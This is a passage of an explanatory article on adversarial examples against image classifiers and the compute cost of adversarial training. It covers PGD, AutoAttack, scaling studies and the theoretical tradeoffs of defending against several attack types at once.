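# Cost-efficient robustness against adversarial examples in large-scale image classification

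## What are adversarial examples, and how does adversarial training resist them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph by no more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave it a different label. Adversarial examples are a security problem wherever someone has a reason to fool the classifier, as with a self-driving car's cameras.

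Adversarial training is the most dependable defence so far. It generates adversarial examples as the model learns and trains the model to classify them correctly. This is computationally demanding because generating each example takes extra runs through the network, so much research has tried to reduce the computation without losing the protection.

### Classifiers and datasets

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A neural network turns the list into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

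Training uses a loss to measure how wrong a prediction is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 2.3 when p = 0.1. A forward pass through the network computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The backward pass can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. An attacker who has this input gradient can tell which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

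Four datasets recur in this research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the smallest images, which are 32×32 pixels. ImageNet, the largest dataset, has 1,000 classes of photographs, which most networks receive as 224×224 crops. Tiny-ImageNet shrinks images from 200 of those classes to 64×64. ImageNette keeps ten easily distinguished classes at a realistic size. Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software, counts 13,394 images in it, and the catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow offers full-size, 320-pixel and 160-pixel versions. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai created ImageNette because testing ideas on all of ImageNet takes so long.

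| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training images | Test or validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNette | 10 | varies; 160 px, 320 px or full size | 9,469 | 3,925 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | varies; usually cropped to 224×224 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |

With three colour channels, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and a 224×224 ImageNet crop is one of 150,528, 49 times as many.

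Such faint changes work partly because an image is a long list of numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n inputs, the weights have average magnitude m, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, so even a small ε can have a large effect when n is large. They hypothesize that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

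### What an attacker may change

An attacker who could replace the whole image would always succeed, so any claim of robustness must limit what the attacker can change. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) writes it as the set of all valid images z whose distance from the original x is at most ε. Most work measures this distance with an ℓp norm of the change δ = z − x, which makes the set an ℓp ball of radius ε.

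- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by a little, which looks like faint noise over the whole picture.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares. The attacker can spread a small change widely or concentrate a larger one in one region.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. It suits sparse attacks, which alter a few pixels a great deal and leave the rest alone.

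*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses the radii that are now customary when one model must resist ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. These are 8/255, 0.5 and 12, respectively, on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 2 and 255 on ImageNet.

These budgets are easier to compare as changes to pixel values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every number in a CIFAR-10 image move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers, moves each by about 2.3 steps. An ℓ1 budget of 12 moves each by only about one step if spread evenly, or it can turn four black pixels white. On ImageNet, the ℓ1 budget of 255 can turn 85 of an image's roughly 50,000 pixels from black to white.

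None of these balls contains another, so a model can resist one kind of change and fail on another. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. Turning one black pixel white is well within the ℓ1 budget but far outside the other two.

Many changes that leave an image recognisable fall outside all three balls. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) points out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance but no visible difference. The paper's attack, StAdv, moves pixels without changing their colours. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the old one. An optimiser searches for displacements that cause a misclassification, with a penalty for moving neighbouring pixels differently, so the image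 is warped slightly and smoothly. StAdv succeeded 99.56% of the time against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

An attacker can also change an image's colours. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, an attack that uses a single function to map every colour in the image to a new one, so that all pixels of the same red become the same slightly different red. Because this preserves shapes and shading, the changes can be larger than pixel-by-pixel noise before anyone notices. The attack cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%.

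Patch attacks visibly alter the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a printable sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never photographed. A network classified a banana on a table correctly with 97% confidence, but classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed beside the banana. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applied the idea to traffic signs, using plain black or white stickers in the same position on every sign.

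The last family of attacks simulates weather. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adapted an algorithm that normally draws random fog so that the attack sets its parameters. Their snow attack sets the brightness and direction of the flakes. Light adversarial snow did more damage than heavy random snow.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on:

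min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with correct label y, S for the allowed changes, L for the loss and E for the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even in this worst case. In practice, the procedure runs an attack on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. The formula doesn't require S to be an ℓp ball, though most published models use one.

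If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the resulting loss were small for every image, no allowed attack could succeed. But a deep network's loss has many local maxima, and no practical method guarantees finding the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The local maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks reach about the same loss wherever they start, but it doesn't rule out that a different kind of attack could do better.

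The attack they used is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ ball, each step has three parts:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
2. Move every number by a fixed step size α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
3. Project, meaning that any number which has left the allowed range goes back to the nearest permitted value.

We can work through this by hand for an image with two pixels, a = 0.50 and b = 0.40. With a radius of 0.10, a must stay between 0.40 and 0.60 and b between 0.30 and 0.50. The step size is 0.06. Suppose the loss near this image is a + 10(a − 0.53)(b − 0.40), which starts at 0.50. Its gradient is 1 + 10(b − 0.40) with respect to a and 10(a − 0.53) with respect to b.

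| Step | Gradient | After the move | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, −0.3) | (0.56, 0.34) | (0.56, 0.34) | 0.542 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.62, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.600 |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.7) | (0.66, 0.46) | (0.60, 0.46) | 0.642 |
| 4 | (1.6, 0.7) | (0.66, 0.52) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.670 |

The first step lowers the second pixel's value. By the second step, the gradient for that pixel has changed sign, so the attack raises it instead. The attack ends in the corner of the allowed square where the loss is highest.

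The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is the same procedure with a single step as long as the radius: x + ε · sign(input gradient). In the example it moves straight to (0.60, 0.30), where the loss is 0.53, barely above the starting value, because it computes the gradient only once and misses the change of sign in the second gradient. For a linear classifier the sign never changes, so FGSM finds the exact worst case. On real networks the gap between the two attacks depends on how much the loss surface curves within the ball, and it tends to widen with the radius.

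Attacks under the other norms differ only in how they step and project. An ℓ2 attack steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and projects by shrinking any change longer than ε to length ε. An ℓ1 attack concentrates its change on the few input values with the largest gradients. Under every norm, each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and these passes account for most of the compute used in adversarial training.

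### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. It reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a stronger, 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. By 2022, Croce and Hein had measured 65.6% robust accuracy at the same radius, on a far larger network that was also trained on extra images.

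Against several attacks, the demanding measure is union accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack on a list. It can be much lower than the accuracy on any single attack, because different attacks may break different images. Take five test images and three attacks:

| Image | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Survives all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
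| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | no |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | no |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong | no |
| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Averaging the three columns gives 60%, but an attacker who can pick the best attack for each image fools the model on four out of five images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define both measures in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and argue that union accuracy is the more natural one for security. The two measures also differ widely in practice. In Croce and Hein's 2022 experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ2 attacks kept 68.7% accuracy under ℓ2, 27.3% under ℓ∞ and 25.3% under ℓ1. Its average accuracy was 40.5% and its union accuracy was 20.9%.

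A weak attack makes any model look robust, so researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts against the model if any of the four succeeds.

Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, but when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can round to zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. The other version therefore uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if the network scales all its logits up, and it targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that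 help.

The mixture matters because some defences stop one kind of attack but not another. One CIFAR-10 defence in the 2020 tests kept 79.28% accuracy against FAB but 20.44% against Square Attack. Under all four attacks together it kept 18.50%, while its developers had reported 52.4%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for 48 of the 49 models without random components, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The network of Mądry and colleagues did comparatively well, at 44.04%.

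AutoAttack has since become the standard test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had used it to score more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Multi-norm studies sometimes run only its two Auto-PGD attacks to save time. Croce and Hein did this in 2022 because they had found that these two attacks give an accurate estimate of robustness for adversarially trained models.

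## Why does training against every attack type cost so much on large images?

To score well on union accuracy, a model has to be trained against every attack on the list. Each attack must run again for every batch, because the weights have changed since the last one and old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network. The total compute is the number of passes per batch, times the compute per pass, times the number of batches. More attack types increase the passes per batch, larger images increase the compute per pass, and larger datasets increase the number of batches.

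### Counting the passes

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch, and each PGD step adds one more of each. Training with a k-step attack therefore takes 2(k + 1) passes per batch, or roughly k + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi et al., 2019) gives the same estimate.

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two procedures for training against several attack types, and both begin by running every attack on every image. MAX training then updates the weights using only each image's highest-loss adversarial example, while AVG training uses the average loss over all of them. Suppose the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on a photograph reach losses of 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. MAX training uses only the ℓ2 version, while AVG training uses all three and lowers their mean loss, 0.73. AVG training suits average accuracy, and MAX training suits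 union accuracy because an attacker free to choose among the attacks would also pick the ℓ2 version.

With n attacks of k steps each, the attacks take 2nk passes. MAX training adds two passes for the update, for a total of 2(nk + 1), plus a final forward pass on each candidate to find the strongest example. AVG training updates the weights on n versions of every image and takes 2n(k + 1) passes. With three ten-step attacks, MAX takes 62 passes, excluding those final forward passes, and AVG takes 66, so the choice between them hardly affects the compute required.

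Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, timed training on batches of ImageNet images. They used Swin-B, a mid-sized transformer (a type of network that splits an image into patches and compares them with one another). On eight V100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), ordinary training took 0.749 seconds per batch and three-step PGD training took 2.943 seconds, which is 3.9 times as long. This is close to the factor of 4 expected from the number of passes.

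They estimate that a full training run of 100 epochs (100 rounds through the training set) takes roughly a week. The table below uses that week as the time for three-step training and scales everything else by the number of passes. Only the first two batch times were measured.

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | 100 epochs on eight V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 | 2 days |
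| One attack, 3 steps | 8 | 2.9 | 1 week |
| One attack, 10 steps | 22 | 8.1 | 19 days |
| Three attacks, 10 steps, MAX | 62 | 23 | 54 days |
| Twelve attacks, 10 steps, MAX | 242 | 89 | 7 months |

Twelve attack types is not an excessive number, since the three norms, warping, recolouring, stickers, fog and snow already make eight. The week-long estimate is for training that starts from a network already trained on clean images. Training from scratch takes 300 epochs, which would increase the time in the last row to about 21 months. More machines would shorten the wait, since the attacks can run in parallel, but they wouldn't reduce the total computation.

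Counting passes is slightly crude because some take more computation than others. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted arithmetic operations instead. The backward pass of a weight update takes about as much computation as two forward passes. An attack step needs only the input gradient, so its backward pass takes about as much as one. Ordinary training then takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, and k-step PGD training takes 2k + 3. For ten steps, that is 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 11 times when counting passes. The paper's own ten-step training took nine times as much as ordinary training because it used TRADES, a loss that also compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image.

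Measured training times can show which estimate is closer. Shafahi and colleagues report them for a WideResNet (a wide convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | PGD steps | Ratio to ordinary training, by passes | By arithmetic | By measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
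| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

The measured time falls between the two estimates in every row. Counting passes is therefore a fair guide, though it overstates the ratio by up to about a quarter. For twelve ten-step attacks, the two estimates are 121 and 81 times the computation of ordinary training, and most people can't afford either.

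### What image size adds

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so the same layers do about 49 times as much arithmetic on a 224×224 ImageNet crop as on a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet also has about 26 times as many training images, so one epoch takes roughly 1,250 times as much computation for the same network. Networks designed for ImageNet reduce this gap by shrinking the image in their first few layers.

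Adversarial training takes a lot of arithmetic even on small images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten-step adversarial training of their WideResNets on CIFAR-10 takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The usual estimate for training a language model is 6 × N × D, where D is the number of word fragments. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine between the two estimates. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because the network uses each weight at many positions in the image, and larger images have more positions.

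The computation a transformer needs depends on image size in much the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that shrinking the training images from 224×224 to 112×112 cut the computation to a quarter.

### Are larger images also harder to defend?

Apart from the cost of each pass, high dimension may make robustness itself harder to learn. Take the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues again, with d inputs, and give every weight the size 1/√d, so that the list of weights has length 1 whatever d is. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction then moves the model's score by

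d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

With ε = 4/255, this change in the score is about 0.87 at CIFAR-10 size and 6.1 at ImageNet size. Random noise has far less effect because most of its changes cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 4/255, the score typically moves by about 0.016 at either size.

However, this doesn't prove that large images are less secure. Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image by turning each pixel into a 7×7 block of identical pixels, and divide each weight by 7 so that the weight vector keeps the same Euclidean length. The attacker can now change the score by seven times as much, but the score is also seven times as large, because each of the 49 copies contributes a seventh of the original amount. The attack is therefore exactly as strong as before relative to the score. Extra inputs make the model more vulnerable when they bring many weak clues that it has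 to add up.

Tramèr and Boneh analyse a model of this kind, which they take from earlier work. Each of d features equals the label (+1 or −1) times α/√d, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but with α = 3, the sign of the features' sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 2α/√d towards the other class makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. This shift is 0.11 standard deviations at CIFAR-10 size and only 0.015 at ImageNet size. They warn that such data are much simpler than real images, so the result needn't mean that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesise that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties of these weak features.

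### Data and network size

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness can take many more training examples than clean accuracy. In its main model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds of points with opposite centres. At a suitable noise level, one training example is enough to classify new points accurately. Under an ℓ∞ attack of fixed radius, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d to classify them accurately, where d is the number of input dimensions. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet dimensions would multiply that number by seven.

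The proof depends heavily on how the data is distributed. In the same paper's second model, every feature takes one of two values. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value needs no extra examples, because rounding erases small perturbations. Natural photographs fit neither model, so the √d rule is more useful as evidence that a data gap can exist than as an estimate of its size.

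Real networks do have such a gap. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Schmidt and colleagues also showed that a network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images and do much worse on test images. Wang and colleagues tested whether more varied data helps. They trained the same transformer on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and then with ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million that includes them, processing the same number of samples in each run. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 54.7% to 56.1% at equal compute, and doubling the compute on the larger collection raised it to 58.3%. The extra data helped, but most of the gain came with the longer run.

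The best-known theoretical result on network size comes from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). It is a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms. About n parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, which is 150 million for CIFAR-10 and 190 billion for ImageNet.

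The proof assumes the weights are bounded and the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average. Gaussian data have this property. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so the relevant d may be much smaller, as Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, but the largest adversarial training runs use most of their images only a few times. A smaller Lipschitz constant also doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy, which depends on how the network behaves near test images.

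In experiments, larger networks are more robust if they have enough data. On ImageNet alone, Wang and colleagues gained only 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy by moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H, which took more than three times the compute. With ImageNet-21K and a longer training schedule, the same move raised robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.5%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 existing models under black-box attacks and found that model size mattered more than data. A tenfold increase in model size cut attackers' success by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data cut it by 3.2%.

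### The largest runs

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ FLOPs to train a single CIFAR-10 classifier, a very large WideResNet. They trained it on 500 million samples, about seven-eighths of them synthetic images from generative models. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where the previous best was 71.07%. The network is first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification.

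Before that run, they trained more than 200 smaller configurations to learn how robustness depends on scale. They fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A full version of the formula adjusts B and E for the quality of the synthetic images. For any compute budget, the formula gives the best split between network size and number of images.

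By this measure, an earlier record-holder with 267 million parameters was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger one. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the compute to run, so some of the compute that robustness appeared to require was poorly allocated.

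The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% with further scaling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs, which is up to a billion times the compute of their best run. This long extrapolation assumes that training methods stay the same, and it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Even so, scaling alone would be practical only if the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

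The 90% ceiling exists because some attacks make the object unrecognisable or draw a convincing object of another class. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified, and the team judged 727 of them invalid for these reasons. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the result suggests that no amount of compute could or should bring the score to 100%. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

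In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether the synthetic images resemble the benchmark's test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. If they do, part of the gain from hundreds of millions of extra images wouldn't carry over to new photographs.

Wang and colleagues carried out the largest ImageNet run with published compute figures. They used their method, AdvXL, to train a billion-parameter transformer on about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Most of the training used 84×84 images and a weak two-step attack. A much shorter final stage used larger images and three steps. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, compared with the previous best of 59.6%. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%.

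This took about 12 times the compute of the previous best run. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 250 times as much. Returns were already diminishing at the highest levels of compute. A smaller network of the same kind reached 69.8%, and gaining another 1.2 percentage points took 60% more compute.

AdvXL trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks improved too. The network had 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 75, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the previous best ℓ∞-trained models. This is some evidence that scale can partly replace training against more attack types. However, the ℓ1 test was fairly mild, since multi-norm studies on ImageNet usually allow a radius of 255. The network's ℓ1 accuracy was also still far below its ℓ∞ accuracy.

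The highest ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack known in 2026 appears to be the 71.54% that Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They scaled up both the network and the supply of synthetic images. They also had to develop ways to limit oscillation in the training loss and overfitting to the adversarial examples. Their result is only about half a point above AdvXL's, whereas AdvXL had improved on its predecessor by 11.4 points.

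### Who can't afford it

Even the record runs are small by the standards of a company that trains language models. Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²² FLOPs to train by the 6 × N × D estimate, which is up to 40 times the compute of the CIFAR-10 record.

Universities and small companies usually have much less computing power than large technology companies. Of two ImageNet experiments with adversarial training, one from 2018 used 53 P100 GPUs and one from 2019 used 128 V100s, which Shafahi and colleagues described as far beyond the reach of most organisations. Hardware has improved since, but so have the networks people want to protect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, at MIT, started from a trained network to save two weeks per run, and switched to a smaller architecture for experiments that needed many runs. AdvXL depended partly on computing support from Google's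 research programmes. In October 2025, Wang, Mo and colleagues wrote in *Generalist++* that the cost still limited adversarial training on large datasets, and they cut their own attack from ten steps to three for ImageNet.

Using three steps per attack also cuts training against twelve attacks from 242 passes to 74, so a run takes a little over two months on the eight V100s in the earlier table. That run produces one finished model, but choosing the attack strengths and learning rate takes several more. The whole process may start again when the data change or someone publishes a new attack.

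### Why the list never closes

An attacker can also combine attacks already on the list. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on networks MAX-trained against ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. Their combined attack divides the budget between the two. At an even split, it can rotate the image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30, shift it up to 1.5 pixels instead of 3, and add noise of half the usual radius. The attack tries different splits and keeps the most damaging result. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% against the two separate attacks to 56.0% against the combination. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

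Combining two kinds of ℓp noise lowers accuracy much less. For a linear classifier, an even blend of two perturbations moves the score by the average of their full-strength effects, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Neural networks are close enough to linear near an image for this to hold approximately. When Tramèr and Boneh allowed blends of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Rotating an image moves its contents instead of adding something to each pixel, so the averaging argument doesn't apply to rotations.

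A defender could add the combinations to the training list, but their number grows quickly. Twelve attacks form 66 pairs, and training on all 78 single attacks and pairs would take 1,562 passes per batch even if each pair needed only ten steps. Combinations of three would add 220 more attacks.

New types of attack also keep appearing. A defender who had trained against all three norms in 2017 would have missed the warping attack of 2018 and the recolouring and snow attacks of 2019. To avoid running a separate attack for each type during training, a defender would need a single attack that searches all the allowed sets at once. Tramèr and Boneh left this as an open problem, and they expect it to be hard when the sets barely overlap, as with the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls.

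## Can one model resist several attack types at once?

Even with unlimited compute, it might not be possible to train a model that resists several types of attack at once, because the features that survive one attack can be the ones another destroys. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict is unavoidable for one simple kind of data. Nobody has proved it for photographs, and experiments suggest that imperfect training causes at least part of the difficulty there.

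### Data on which no classifier can win

The proof uses the weak features from the previous section and adds one strong feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y most of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features has mean y·η, where η = α/√d, and the same noise as before.

Every classifier provably has an average error of at least 1/2 against two attacks, one that makes ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and one that makes ℓ1 changes of up to 2. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 has an error of exactly 1/2, so no classifier can do better than this one on this measure.

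Take d = 10,000 and α = 2, which makes η = 0.02. For a positive example, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose the strong feature is also right 97.7% of the time.

- An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, and the mean of their sum from 200 to −200. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.96.
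- An ℓ1 change of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1. If the attacker spends it on the weak features instead, their sum moves by only 2.

| Classifier | Accuracy with no attack | Under the ℓ∞ attack | Under the ℓ1 attack | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Uses only the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
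| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An input whose strong feature looks positive and whose weak features look negative shows why no cleverer combination works. It could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. Both cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so predicting +1 is right in the first case and wrong in the second. A classifier therefore loses as much accuracy against one attack as it gains against the other. More data or a larger network can't help, because the label can no longer be determined from the attacked input.

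Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. They place the features on a grid and let the attacker swap the strong feature into any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. ℓ∞ noise defeats a classifier that ignores all 49 positions and uses the remaining weak features. If the classifier relies on the strong feature, the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones.

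The average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against noise, and another can do so against shifts. But any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%, according to a numerical estimate.

### What blending two attacks adds

The conflict depends on the budgets. Suppose we lower the ℓ∞ budget in the example from 0.04 to 0.03 and raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3. Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that is now right at least 65% of the time, even if the attacker picks the better attack for each input. It adds two scores:

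3 × (sign of the strong feature) + 0.02 × (sum of the weak features)

For a typical positive example, the first score is 3 and the second averages 4. The ℓ∞ attack lowers the second score by 6. The ℓ1 attack changes the first score from 3 to −3 and barely affects the second. After either attack, the total averages about 1. The classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the damage from a large change to that feature.

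A blended attack defeats this classifier. It uses two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the mean of each weak feature to zero, and one-third of the ℓ1 budget to move the strong feature to zero. The features then contain no information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. A classifier that resists two attacks separately can therefore have no resistance to a mixture of them.

This can only happen to a non-linear classifier, and the CIFAR-10 network in the earlier blending experiment behaved much more like a linear one.

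Combining noise with rotations did more damage, and the proof for linear classifiers shows how. A short move may be enough to put the strong feature in its most harmful position. The attacker then loses nothing by giving up longer moves and can use the rest of the budget for noise.

### How much of this applies to photographs?

In the theorem's data, the attacks erase the evidence for the label, so a person couldn't classify the result either. But people can usually still recognise a photograph after a small ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 change, so the information is still there, and the theorem doesn't limit how well a model could use it. The theorem is more useful for explaining what may go wrong when a network relies on features that one attack can erase.

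The theorem also suggests that ℓ1 attacks work by changing a few strong features a lot. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested something close to this by capping how far an ℓ1 attack could change any single number. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network that they tried, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or lower. Ordinary networks are therefore vulnerable to ℓ1 changes even when the attacker has to spread them over many numbers.

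Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks looked a little more like the theorem's example. The ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh designed, kept its full success on the ImageNet network under a cap of 4/255. The SLIDE result is harder to interpret because adding the cap also changed the attack's projection step.

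### Training on several attacks together

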